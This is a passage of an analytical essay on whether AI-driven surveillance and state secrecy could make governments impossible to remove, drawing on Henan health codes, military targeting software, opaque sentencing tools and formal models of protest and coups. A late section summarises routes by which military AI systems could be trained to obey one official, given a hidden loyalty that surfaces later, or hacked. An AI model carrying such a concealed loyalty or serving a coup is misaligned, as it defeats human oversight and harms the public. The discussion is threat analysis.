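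China's health codes show how easily officials can distort data. During the pandemic, phone apps gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a red code barred its holder from public transport and public places. Thornton's *Grid Meets Web* explains that local governments could change the rules behind the colours and choose some of the data that went into them. In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze withdrawals, and depositors began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. In June their codes turned red. Local staff at first suggested database errors, the state-run newspaper Global Times reported. The official inquiry found that two city officials had ordered red codes for the banks' customers and three other people had carried out the order, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. The order affected 1,317 customers,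 of whom 446 saw the change after reaching Henan and 871 while elsewhere.

Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the Zhengzhou red codes as a failure of control by threshold, but the software predicted nothing. Somebody obtained a list of the banks' customers, and the system then did what the officials wanted. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* points out that the inquiry didn't say how the list was obtained. The plan went wrong for the officials when depositors complained online and national media took up the story, and the authorities punished all five. The punishments deterred less than one might expect, since more depositors were reporting red codes three weeks later, according to Sixth Tone. Despite the codes, several thousand people gathered in Zhengzhou that summer, and police and men in white shirts beat many of them.

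The end of China's "zero-covid" policy in December 2022 is a bigger and more disputed case. Anastasopoulos and Lian call it "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens its controls until the public rebels and then abruptly loosens them. Pei (2023), in *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid*, gives more weight to the Omicron variant, which the controls could no longer contain, and to the ruinous cost for local governments. Pei treats the November protests as secondary, though they turned a planned gradual exit into a sudden one. In the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a Communist Party newspaper, considers the protests a major factor. Pei's ordering fits the dates better, since the leadership had begun to relax the rules on 10 November, two weeks before the protests. Either way, the thresholds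 were for exposure to a virus, so the episode is weak evidence about how well software finds dissidents.

China's zero-Covid policy is much better evidence about what information reaches the country's leaders. Reported infections fell in the two weeks around the party congress of October 2022, and Pei cannot tell whether local officials had tightened controls or the health commission had hidden cases. Few officials dared to stock up on fever medicine or add hospital beds, because preparing for the end of the policy could look like disloyalty to Xi Jinping. The commission reported 4,128 cases on 23 December, the day it later identified as the peak of the wave. The government's chief epidemiologist estimated that 80 percent of the population caught the virus between early December and mid-January. The end of mass testing explains part of the gap, but the government still knew very little about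 how far the virus had spread.

AI could let the central government bypass its own officials. Roberts suggests that a government that reads raw data by machine relies less on people with interests of their own. That is plausible for anything a sensor can record. A ministry in Beijing could have followed the epidemic through hospital admissions or crematorium workloads without asking any mayors. But people still have to configure such systems, and one of the five punished in Henan was a deputy manager at the city's data company. AI also does not make it safe for a subordinate to tell the leader that his signature policy has failed.

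### The dictator's dilemma

Citizens distort the record most when they pretend to be content. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) calls this preference falsification, here meaning hiding one's real political views in public out of fear. Each person weighs the rewards of openly supporting the government against the discomfort of pretending, and it becomes safer to stop pretending as more people join the opposition.

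A toy example shows why this makes revolutions so hard to foresee. Ten people all dislike the government. The first will protest alone, the second will join if one other person is protesting, the third if two others are, and so on, so all ten end up protesting. If the second person were slightly more cautious and waited for two others, the first would protest alone. The two groups are almost equally discontented, and even an honest opinion poll could miss the difference between them.

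Iran is Kuran's main case. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. The Soviet Union supported him until the last few weeks. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told his associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

Repression therefore makes a ruler less sure of his own support, because the more people fear him, the less they tell him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe named this the dictator's dilemma. *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship* (Wintrobe, 2001) concludes that repression alone is not enough, and that successful dictators also win the loyalty of at least some groups. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania learned of his unpopularity in December 1989, four days before his execution, when a crowd that party officials had assembled to cheer him began to jeer.

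Whether the dilemma actually makes repressive rulers less secure is another matter. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, built a model to find out. A ruler sees signs of public support and must decide whether to mobilise his security forces, which is costly, or trust the applause. If he is unpopular and does not mobilise, a challenge will topple him. The chance that he really is popular, given that people are cheering, is

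$$\Pr(\text{popular} \mid \text{cheering}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated chance, before anyone cheers, that the ruler is popular, and $q$ is the chance that people cheer for an unpopular ruler, which rises with repression. Suppose $p$ is 40 percent. In a mild regime where $q$ is 25 percent, cheering raises the estimate to 73 percent. In a harsh regime where $q$ is 90 percent, cheering raises it only to 43 percent, so the ruler learns very little from it.

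But repression also makes mobilising cheaper, because the security forces are already on the payroll. In the model, a very repressive ruler ignores public shows of support, mobilises every time and stays in power. Moderately repressive rulers are in the most danger, because they sometimes gamble that the support is sincere when their opponents are betting against it. The model assumes that mobilisation always works, which makes the harshest rulers look safer than they are, since troops sometimes refuse to shoot.

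It also assumes that the ruler and his opponents know equally little about his popularity. Software that reads private messages would change that by informing only the ruler. People would be careful about what they say in private too, but probably less so than in public, so AI could ease the dilemma without ending it. The uncertainty most likely to remain is about what people will do when others start to act, because many of them do not know themselves. After the blank-page protests, Chinese security officials searched for the "foreign forces" behind them, although, as Thornton argues, the interests that drove the protests were unorganised. Unlike a conspiracy, a crowd that forms over a weekend may have no leader or trail of messages for software to find until it forms.

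### Ruling without good predictions

A government can do a lot of damage just by identifying people, without predicting anything. After a protest, the police can compare footage of the crowd with the photographs on identity cards. If they film 1,000 people and the software names 99 percent of them correctly, it makes ten mistakes, compared with 9,999 when it searches the whole city for hidden organisers. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people whom the state already has on file. Chinese authorities detained or pressured some of the blank-page protesters afterwards. Identifying protesters comes too late to prevent the first protest, but can make the next one much smaller.

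Even poor detection can frighten people. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. They expect the bluff to collapse once people see the system fail, and cite research showing that people rely less on an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. That research concerns whether people take a computer's advice, which is a different question from whether they fear the police who use it.

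A state can also deter opposition with an inaccurate list of suspects. In the city of a million, only one suspect in a hundred is an organiser, but an organiser has a 99 percent chance of being on the list and anyone else has a 1 percent chance, so organising opposition is still extremely dangerous. Fear stops working when loyal people are nearly as likely to suffer as disloyal ones, because obedience then no longer keeps them safe. Even a list that is 99 percent wrong can leave a large gap between those two risks.

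Some regimes hardly mind false alarms. In June 2017, the authorities in Xinjiang sent about two thirds of the people the platform had flagged in one week to the camps, which suggests that they did not much care how many were harmless. Mass detention has practical limits. If the test in the example were used on all 1.4 billion people in China, it would flag about 14 million, far more than the state could plausibly lock up. But the state could easily refuse them all train tickets.

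## Does AI make the actions of the state harder to see?

The lock-in argument also requires that the state become no more transparent as its citizens become more legible to it. Governments kept secrets long before they had AI, and most of the secrecy around their software today rests on old legal rules, so what matters here is how much secrecy AI adds.

### Classified systems that their own users cannot explain

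*The Double Black Box* (2025), by University of Virginia law professor Ashley Deeks, describes two black boxes, one inside the other. The outer box is the ordinary secrecy around national security, and the inner one is an AI system whose reasoning its operators cannot reconstruct. An inspector with the right clearance used to be able to get past the secrecy and question the officer who made a decision. Now the officer may know only that the software ranked one target above another.

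Faiza Patel (2025), reviewing the book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, expects government lawyers to struggle to trace the data behind an AI system, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not learn how much autonomy a weapon had, or whether AI helped to write a key intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

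The American air campaign against Iran in 2026 is the best-documented case so far. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that the military paired Anthropic's software with Maven, a targeting platform built by Palantir. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that Congress lacked the detail to know whether a person approves every strike, and that he was "not looking for detail like that." Rob Wittman, a Republican on the same committee, was sure that a person approves every strike.

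Other facts became public through a book and a lawsuit. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), a journalist's book revealed in March 2026 that the military had used Maven in targeting since at least 2019, when it helped to kill the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. In June, in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI, a Pentagon official said under oath that the company's chatbot, Grok, had contributed to the work behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

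Government secrecy currently seems to hide much more than the opacity of AI models does. After a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed at least 175 people, Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon whether Maven had picked out the school and whether a person had checked, Common Dreams reported. Pentagon officials could answer both questions without understanding how a neural network works. No one has publicly blamed an AI error, and Just Security notes more recent reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

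Once an investigator had access to the system, the opacity of the model itself would matter. In early tests Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and only 30 percent in snow. An investigator can't tell from those averages why it selected a particular building. But if the military has kept the exact version of the software and its inputs, the investigator can run the case again with one detail changed, which is impossible with a human officer's decision.

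### Vendors' trade secrets

Sometimes the government cannot see how its own system works because it bought the system from a company. The leading American case is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and his sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge relied partly on those scores in sentencing him to six years in prison.

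The developer would not disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not contest the accuracy of a calculation he was not shown. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him 7-0, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). But it held that a score may not decide a sentence by itself, and that judges must receive a written warning that the company keeps its method secret. The court also noted that Wisconsin had never tested the tool on its own population, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017.

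The judge who sentenced Loomis knew no more about the formula than Loomis did. Gizmodo reports that federal agencies likewise lack critical information about some of their riskiest AI systems, and that industry wants to keep it that way. When the White House drafted rules on buying AI, the US Chamber of Commerce argued that the government "should not request any specific training data".

Courts can order disclosure, as a federal court did in *United States v. Ellis* when it required Cybergenetics to show the defence the code of its DNA-analysis software. With a similar order, Loomis would have learned nearly everything about how COMPAS scored him, because COMPAS combined questionnaire answers with a criminal record. A defendant who received the billions of numbers inside a large neural network would learn much less.

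### Who may sue, and what defendants learn

American courts will hear a challenge to secret government surveillance only if the person bringing it can show an actual or imminent injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, which the US Supreme Court decided 5-4 in February 2013, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a programme that collects the communications of foreigners abroad. Their work involved calls and emails with the sort of people the programme was likely to target, and some had paid to travel and talk in person instead.

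A majority of the US Supreme Court dismissed the case. It held that a threatened injury had to be "certainly impending" and called the plaintiffs' fears a "speculative chain of possibilities", partly because they had "no actual knowledge" of how the government chose its targets. Only the government had that knowledge, which was classified.

Edward Snowden's leaks began four months later. One of the first documents was an order requiring a Verizon company to hand over its customers' phone records. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, sued over that separate programme, now with proof that an insider had supplied. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that it had standing and that the law did not authorise the programme.

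The *Clapper* majority had offered some reassurance by saying that prosecutors who used evidence from the foreign programme would have to tell the defendant, who could then challenge it. But the Justice Department had not been telling defendants when the programme had led investigators to other evidence. It gave the first such notice in October 2013, after the leaks had drawn attention to the omission.

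Some agencies went further and deliberately hid the origin of a lead, a practice known as parallel construction. Reuters reported in August 2013 that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration passed tips from intercepts and phone databases to police around the country, and that it instructed agents, in training documents, to "recreate" the investigative trail. An agent might learn only that a certain truck would be at a certain place. The police would then find a reason to stop it, and the case file would begin with the traffic stop.

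AI makes such tips more common and easier to disguise. In 2024 the Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations in which police in 15 states had used facial recognition. Officers routinely failed to tell the people they arrested about the software, and often wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". A false match is then very hard to contest, because the defendant doesn't know there was a match.

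### Decisions without reasons

Automated decisions can be hard for people to understand even when the state isn't keeping them secret. In 2016 Arkansas replaced nurses' judgment with a formula for deciding how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who entered her answers could not tell her why, as Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, a preprint on automated welfare decisions, argues that such tools govern by statistical patterns, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible and leads to unusual cases being mishandled.

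Using a formula can also make the state's mistakes easier to prove. Legal aid lawyers sued, and the case showed that the vendor had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours of care. If a hundred nurses had each been a little too strict, the errors would have been very hard to prove. Because one formula made the same mistake every time, a single lawsuit could expose it for everyone.

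Federal agencies in the United States now publish lists of their AI systems, but the lists explain little. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes an April 2026 release with 3,611 active or planned uses, 70 percent more than in the last year of the Biden administration. Most entries are one sentence long. One covers a Palantir tool that scans grant applications in the health department and flags those that don't fit the administration's policies. A rejected applicant might never hear of the tool. France, by contrast, has required officials since 2016 to tell people when an algorithm was used in a decision about them and to let a human reconsider the decision.

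The Department of Homeland Security, which has the most sensitive systems, has been among the least forthcoming. FedScoop (2026) reported that the department published its updated AI inventory in July 2026, months after the April deadline, and made heavy use of a procedure for exempting tools that the rules presume to be high-impact, such as those used in law enforcement. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that the department and its immigration agency have not met even the minimal standards set by the Trump administration.

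### What Privacy International could not find out

On 3 November 2026 the London campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an investigation of how British intelligence agencies use AI and how the law regulates that use. The law was easier to investigate because statutes are public. The group found that the agencies can claim exemptions from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the main surveillance statute, the Investigatory Powers Act, has serious gaps.

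For the first part, it relied on leaked documents, "cryptic procurement requests", policy papers and officials' speeches, which yielded a few firm facts. The heads of the CIA and MI6 said in 2024 that their services use AI to summarise material and find key information in "a sea of data". The British government has allocated £330 million over four years to a national security technology fund, some of which may go to AI. The Financial Times reported that Amazon hosts data for the agencies.

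Privacy International had to infer the rest, and says openly that it relied on assumptions drawn from other countries and from what the tools can do. It concluded that the agencies "appear to be" using AI to make sense of vast quantities of data, and that the tools can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships and predict movements. It could not establish which products British agencies use, whose data goes into them, how often they are wrong or whether they have harmed anyone. Its warning that the agencies face "few guardrails or consequences" is therefore well supported on guardrails but much less so on consequences.

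The same group had got further ten years earlier by going to court. The Intercept (2016) reported that Privacy International's lawsuit over bulk datasets had led to the release of confidential files on the agencies' collection of private data. The group said this data could include medical records and the petitions people had signed. The British tribunal that hears such complaints can consider a claim from someone who has no proof of being a target, and can rule on assumed facts, so *Clapper* would probably have gone differently there.

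Britain also has an Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who inspects how public bodies use their surveillance powers. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists AI among the subjects of his oversight. His inspections are a real check, but the public has to rely on his account of what he finds.

### Fewer people who know, and more fear among them

Much of what the public knows about secret programmes came from someone who worked on them. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants are a neglected defence of democracy. They can leak, delay or refuse because politicians cannot fully observe what their officials think and do. States now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can merge records once held in separate systems, so a leader with illiberal aims could identify and punish disloyal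 officials in large numbers.

Nagawa draws on both democracies and authoritarian regimes, and journalists have reported attempts of this kind in both. In April 2025 Reuters quoted people who said that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to monitor staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency, including to look for messages hostile to Musk or President Trump. The agency denied using AI for personnel decisions made with the team, but did not directly say whether it was monitoring staff.

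The Chinese example is better developed. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 on an anti-corruption system called Zero Trust, which cross-checked more than 150 government databases to find officials whose property or family transactions looked suspicious. It had caught 8,721 people since 2012. Several counties switched it off, which suggests that officials will resist being watched if their superiors let them. Its targets were corrupt, and the public had good reason to want them caught, but a ruler could use the same kind of system to find officials who had contact with journalists.

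Catching a leaker is also easier than predicting one, because only people who had access are suspects. After an American outlet received a secret report on Russian hacking in 2017, investigators needed only a print log and an email search to identify the leaker. Six people had printed the report, and one of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the outlet from her work computer. The FBI arrested her before the story appeared.

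Automation adds to this by reducing how many people know. Suppose that $n$ people know a secret and each has an independent chance $p$ of disclosing it in any year. The chance that it survives $t$ years is

$$(1-p)^{nt}$$

| People who know | Chance of surviving ten years if $p$ is 1% | If $p$ is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | almost nil | 14% |
| 10 | 37% | 90% |

Monitoring lowers $p$, the chance that any one official leaks, and automation lowers $n$, the number of officials who know the secret, so together they reduce the risk of a leak far more than either does alone. Real officials don't decide independently. A ruler who needs only ten people would also choose the most loyal ten, which makes a leak even less likely.

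There is little sign yet that automation has removed many of the employees who witness what the state does. In April 2026 the US General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, announced plans to automate a million hours of work a year after losing nearly 40 percent of its staff, according to an article that Transcend (2026) republished. A million hours is about 500 full-time jobs, but the agency had lost several thousand of its roughly 12,000 employees, so the plan does not cover most of their work.

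The officials who remain may also know less. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares AI to the ministers and eunuchs who controlled which documents reached China's emperors. An official who signs a polished draft that software wrote from records it selected keeps the formal authority, but may have seen none of the evidence left out. Even an honest official in this position could tell a court or a newspaper very little.

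### Leaks, logs and software that reads them

There is a good case that digital government is easier to expose than government on paper. Daniel Ellsberg spent months of 1969 photocopying the 7,000 pages of the Pentagon Papers. In 2010 Chelsea Manning copied hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents in a small fraction of the time. Software that many officials need is also hard to hide, which is how Human Rights Watch was able to reverse-engineer the Xinjiang police app and 404 Media obtained a user guide to ELITE.

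AI has made large leaks easier to read. In 2024, New York Times reporters used it to transcribe and search more than 400 hours of leaked meetings of an American election-denial network, about five million words. The same technology that helps a security ministry go through intercepted calls also helps a newspaper go through the ministry's leaked files.

Automated systems can also record every query and result, a more complete account than any official could give from memory. But the government holds the record. An internal audit at the National Security Agency counted 2,776 breaches of its surveillance rules in the year to March 2012. The agency's logs and compliance staff had worked fairly well, but the public learned the number in August 2013 because Edward Snowden had taken a copy of the audit.

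The optimistic case therefore holds only if agencies keep the logs and a court, an inspector or an insider can get them out. The pessimistic case holds only if rulers can keep the few people with access frightened or loyal, and keep judges away, for as long as the secret matters. Open societies have produced evidence for the optimistic case. Arkansas had to explain its formula, Cybergenetics had to show its code, and Congress has required the government to review important surveillance-court opinions for release. Faiza Patel points out that those opinions, even with passages blacked out, have shown the public how some programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the rules.

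Evidence across countries is thin. Niu compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digital administrations have fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. This could be because competent bureaucracies deal with their mistakes out of public view, or because they make fewer mistakes. Niu presents the result as a plausibility probe.

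How long secrets take to come out is another rough test. Maven's part in the al-Baghdadi operation stayed hidden for more than six years, though a US Central Command official had told Bloomberg in February 2024 that Maven was helping to find targets for air strikes in the Middle East. The National Security Agency and its predecessors read copies of Americans' international telegrams for thirty years, until 1975, without any AI. This comparison suggests that AI has not yet made secrets last longer, but it covers only secrets that have come out. The number of AI programmes that are still secret is unknown, and leaks from closed states depend almost entirely on the officials whom Nagawa expects AI to expose.

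## How could unequal visibility make a government impossible to remove?

Authoritarian governments have ended in five main ways:

- An uprising. Tunisians drove out Zine El Abidine Ben Ali in January 2011 after four weeks of protest.
- A coup, or the defection of insiders. General Andrés Rodríguez overthrew Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay in 1989, although his daughter had married Stroessner's son.
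- A failed succession, in which a new leader gives up the system he inherited, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union after 1985.
- War. Vietnam's army expelled the Khmer Rouge from the Cambodian capital in January 1979.
- An election the ruler misjudged. Poland's communists allowed partly free elections in June 1989, and the opposition movement Solidarity won 99 of the 100 seats in the Senate.

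Unequal visibility most directly affects uprisings and elections. Its effect on coups is mixed, and it affects succession and war much less.

Coups remove more authoritarian rulers than uprisings do. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted how 303 authoritarian leaders lost power by unconstitutional means after the Second World War. Coups removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

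Suppose a ruler has a 5 percent chance each year of losing power in one of these ways, with that risk divided among them in Svolik's proportions. If $h$ is the yearly risk, he has a 50 percent chance of staying in power for at least $\ln 0.5 / \ln(1-h)$ years.

| What the ruler manages to prevent | Yearly risk left | Even odds of surviving for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 14 years |
| Uprisings and public pressure | 4% | 17 years |
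| Those and coups | 0.6% | 116 years |
| Those, coups and assassinations | 0.26% | 262 years |

The 5 percent figure is invented, and the table treats the risks as separate when they aren't. A crowd in the capital often prompts the generals to act, so preventing protests also prevents some coups. Svolik also counted the removal of leaders rather than regimes, and many coups just put a different general in charge of the same regime. Still, a government that can only prevent protests is far from lock-in. To have a 50 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, it would have to reduce its total risk from all sources to below 0.07 percent a year.

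### Removing a few people from a crowd

The earlier example of ten discontented people is a small version of a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978. He defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the others join one by one, and soon all 100 are rioting.

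If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter remarked that a newspaper would report the original riot as the work of a crowd of radicals, and the second as one troublemaker among solid citizens.

The police can make the same change on purpose. If they detain the person with threshold 1 beforehand, only one person riots. If they instead detain the person with threshold 20, twenty do. In a crowd this finely balanced, each person who joins triggers the next, so one well-chosen arrest can stop the riot from spreading.

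Real crowds have some slack. Suppose ten people will act alone and the other 90 have thresholds from 1 to 90. The police detain $d$ of the most willing people, and fear makes each of the remaining joiners wait for $k$ more companions than before. Everyone still at liberty ends up protesting only if

$$d + k < 10$$

If people are no more afraid than before, nine arrests leave 91 people protesting, but ten arrests leave only ten, or nobody if the police picked the ten who would have acted alone. If fear makes people wait for five more companions, five arrests are enough. Arresting slightly too few people has little effect, but a government that can find a tenth of the crowd, or frighten the rest a little, can stop a protest that everybody wants to join.

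The police don't know anyone's threshold, but footage of the last protest shows who arrived early, which is a decent substitute. The greater difficulty is that arrests anger the people who hear about them, which makes $k$ negative. If five arrests make everyone else willing to march with five fewer companions, the arrests achieve nothing. Refusing someone a train ticket on the morning of the march gives others much less to be angry about, so the police benefit from secrecy as well as from information.

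### What citizens must know about each other

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast asked why rulers respect limits on their power. In his model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and can violate the rights of either, for instance by seizing property. Each group decides whether to challenge him without knowing what the other will do. A group loses something by challenging him, and a challenge works only if both groups join in. A ruler who can keep them from acting together can therefore rob one group and give the other part of the proceeds in return for not challenging him.

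Suppose, for illustration, that a violation by the ruler leaves each group worse off by 3 and that challenging him leaves a group worse off by 1. A group that knows of the violation and thinks the other will join with probability $q$ expects to gain $3q - 1$ by challenging, so it needs $q$ to be above one third. If each group finds out independently with probability $v$, a group that has found out can expect the other to join with a probability of at most $v$, because the other must also find out before it can join. When $v$ is below one third, neither group challenges the ruler, even if both know of the violation.

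How people find out matters too. If $v$ is one half and the two groups find out independently, a quarter of the violations are known to both. If they read the same front page, and it reports half of the violations, both groups know of that half, and each knows that the other knows.

Weingast was more concerned that people who all see the same act may disagree over whether a ruler has exceeded the limits on their power. He argued that a constitution helps by settling those limits in advance. But agreed limits don't help people who cannot find out that the ruler has exceeded them.

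This kind of shared knowledge was decisive in Chile's plebiscite of October 1988. Augusto Pinochet expected voters to give him another eight years in power. The opposition ran its own count, and before the government conceded, the commander of the air force told reporters that Pinochet appeared to have lost. If Pinochet had then announced a victory, the voters and his fellow officers would all have known it was false, and known that the others knew.

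State opacity is therefore dangerous even without surveillance. A government that read nobody's messages could still be safe from removal if its subjects were never sure that others had noticed its abuses. AI adds to this danger by making it easier to treat each person differently. The bank customers in Henan whose health codes turned red each saw only their own odd result until they compared their experiences online. A state that acts through millions of small individual decisions gives its citizens few events to witness together. It still cannot hide shared hardships such as bread queues, which are visible to everyone in them.

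### When technology helps both sides

Phones and social networks also help the opposition to organise. Dragu and Lupu (2021), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, modelled a contest in which better technology makes life cheaper for both sides. The government chooses an amount $r$ of preventive repression, meaning surveillance, censorship and harassment that stop an opposition from forming. The opposition chooses an amount $p$ of effort to mobilise. If $S(r)$ is the chance that the government smothers the opposition early, and $G(p)$ is the chance that an opposition which survives brings it down, then

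$$\Pr(\text{government falls}) = [1 - S(r)]\,G(p)$$

A government represses more when it expects more mobilisation, but an opposition tries less hard when it expects more repression, because its effort is more likely to be wasted. Better technology therefore always increases both preventive repression and the chance of suppressing the opposition early. Dragu and Lupu show that this holds even for a technology that helps only the opposition, because the government anticipates the threat and represses more.

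Whether the government becomes less likely to fall overall is a separate question, and the model has no general answer. In Dragu and Lupu's worked example, $S(r) = r$ and $G(p) = p$, and the costs are $r^2/2t$ and $p^2/2t$, where $t$ is the level of technology. The government's best choice is then $r = tp$ and the opposition's is $p = t(1-r)$. Solving the two together gives

$$r = \frac{t^2}{1+t^2}, \qquad p = \frac{t}{1+t^2}, \qquad \Pr(\text{government falls}) = \frac{t}{(1+t^2)^2}$$

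| Level of technology $t$ | Chance of smothering the opposition early | Opposition's effort | Chance that the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.24 | 22% |
| 0.58 | 25% | 0.43 | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.40 | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 0.24 | 1% |

Better technology at first makes the government less secure, but past a turning point it makes the government much safer, partly because the opposition gives up. That could reconcile the hopes people had for social media around 2011 with the fears they have now. The location of the turning point depends on the cost formulas, so it should not be given much weight.

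A government that can choose its technologies is even harder to remove. If progress makes only repression easier, the government's chance of falling drops steadily from the start. Dragu and Lupu think this may fit states such as China and Russia, which can block tools that help organisers and keep the ones that help the police. AI probably also helps repression more than organising, because it makes reading a million conversations easy, while persuading a neighbour to risk prison still takes trust.

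The model leaves out coups, elections and anything the government hides. It also covers only one contest, though a government that wins today faces another opposition in ten years.

### The people inside the palace

Watching the public does little to protect a government from insiders. Stroessner's government was famous for stopping opposition early, but his son's father-in-law overthrew him. Monitoring insiders helps more, and the evidence on monitoring officials suggests that AI makes this easier. But someone has to run the surveillance, and in a country where a few people can see everyone, those few are the likeliest plotters. In October 1979, the director of South Korea's intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee dead at dinner. Chun Doo-hwan, the general who led the investigation, headed the army's security command and used that position to seize power.

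AI could also change how a coup works. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar for the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, notes that 60 soldiers took over Dahomey in 1967 and ten took over Ghana in 1981. Such small forces succeed because other units hesitate until it is clear who is winning. Loyal officers face the same problem as Weingast's citizens, because they can stop a coup only if they act together.

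Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group might soon not need soldiers to stage a coup. In the routes Hadshar describes, someone trains military AI systems to obey one official instead of the law, gives them a hidden loyalty that surfaces later, or hacks them. The post announcing *AI-Enabled Coups* rates the danger "comparable in importance to AI takeover", but does not quantify it. The hidden-loyalty route depends on secrecy, because a competent outside audit might find the loyalty before anyone could use it.

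A ruler who already controls the army gains from the same change. Ben Ali fled after he could no longer count on his army. A ruler with an automated army would not have to worry that it might refuse to shoot, but he would still need to know whom it really obeys, and he may be no better at working that out than anyone else.

### Could it last for good?

The economist Bryan Caplan made the classic case that tyranny could last a long time, but he thought better surveillance was "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he argues that totalitarian governments, which try to remake the whole society, were very secure as long as their leaders believed in that aim. Stalin's and Mao's rule was safest while millions starved, and it loosened when their successors were no longer willing to accept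 such suffering. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and the main threat to the regime came from sceptics who rose quietly through the party.

This is a serious problem for the claim that the asymmetry entrenches rulers. Caplan was thinking of cameras aimed at the public, and he allowed that a technology for spotting closet sceptics would be different. Software that reads officials' messages is a step towards such a technology. It would probably catch an official who tells friends that the system is rotten. It is less clear that it would have caught Gorbachev, because Caplan calls his full intentions unclear even in hindsight, and software cannot find a decision that an official has not yet made.

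Later writers argue that AI could remove the need for succession altogether. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work, could preserve a set of goals almost perfectly. Digital systems can be copied and checked against their copies, so errors need not build up as they do when one generation teaches the next. Institutions run by such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years. The argument concerns what would be technically possible, and it assumes that these institutions have already gained enough power to defend themselves.

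80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by Stephen Clare, applies this to the forces that ended earlier regimes. AI might give one state a decisive military lead, find resistance before it grows, and go on carrying out a dictator's wishes after his death. Clare then multiplies three guesses for roughly the next century:

$$0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.05 \approx 0.3\%$$

Clare multiplies three guesses: the chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, the chance that someone tries it, and the chance that the attempt gives them a decisive advantage over rivals and succeeds. Doubling the first two and quadrupling the last would raise the result to 5 percent, and none of those changes would be outlandish. Clare acknowledges the uncertainty.

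Caplan also gives a figure of 5 percent, but his is the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges within a thousand years and lasts for another thousand. He puts the chance at 25 percent if the number of countries falls to one, and at 0.1 percent if it does not fall. These figures imply that he gives a single world state at most a one-in-five chance of forming, and that almost all of the risk he estimates depends on it.

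None of these authors estimates how likely one large country is to end up with a government it can never remove, which is the question most people would ask. That chance must be higher than the chance for the whole world. Clare lists the scenario and notes that such a government could buy or steal the technology it needs. But his last guess requires an advantage over rivals abroad, which a government that only wants to rule its own people might not need.

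### What might still bring it down

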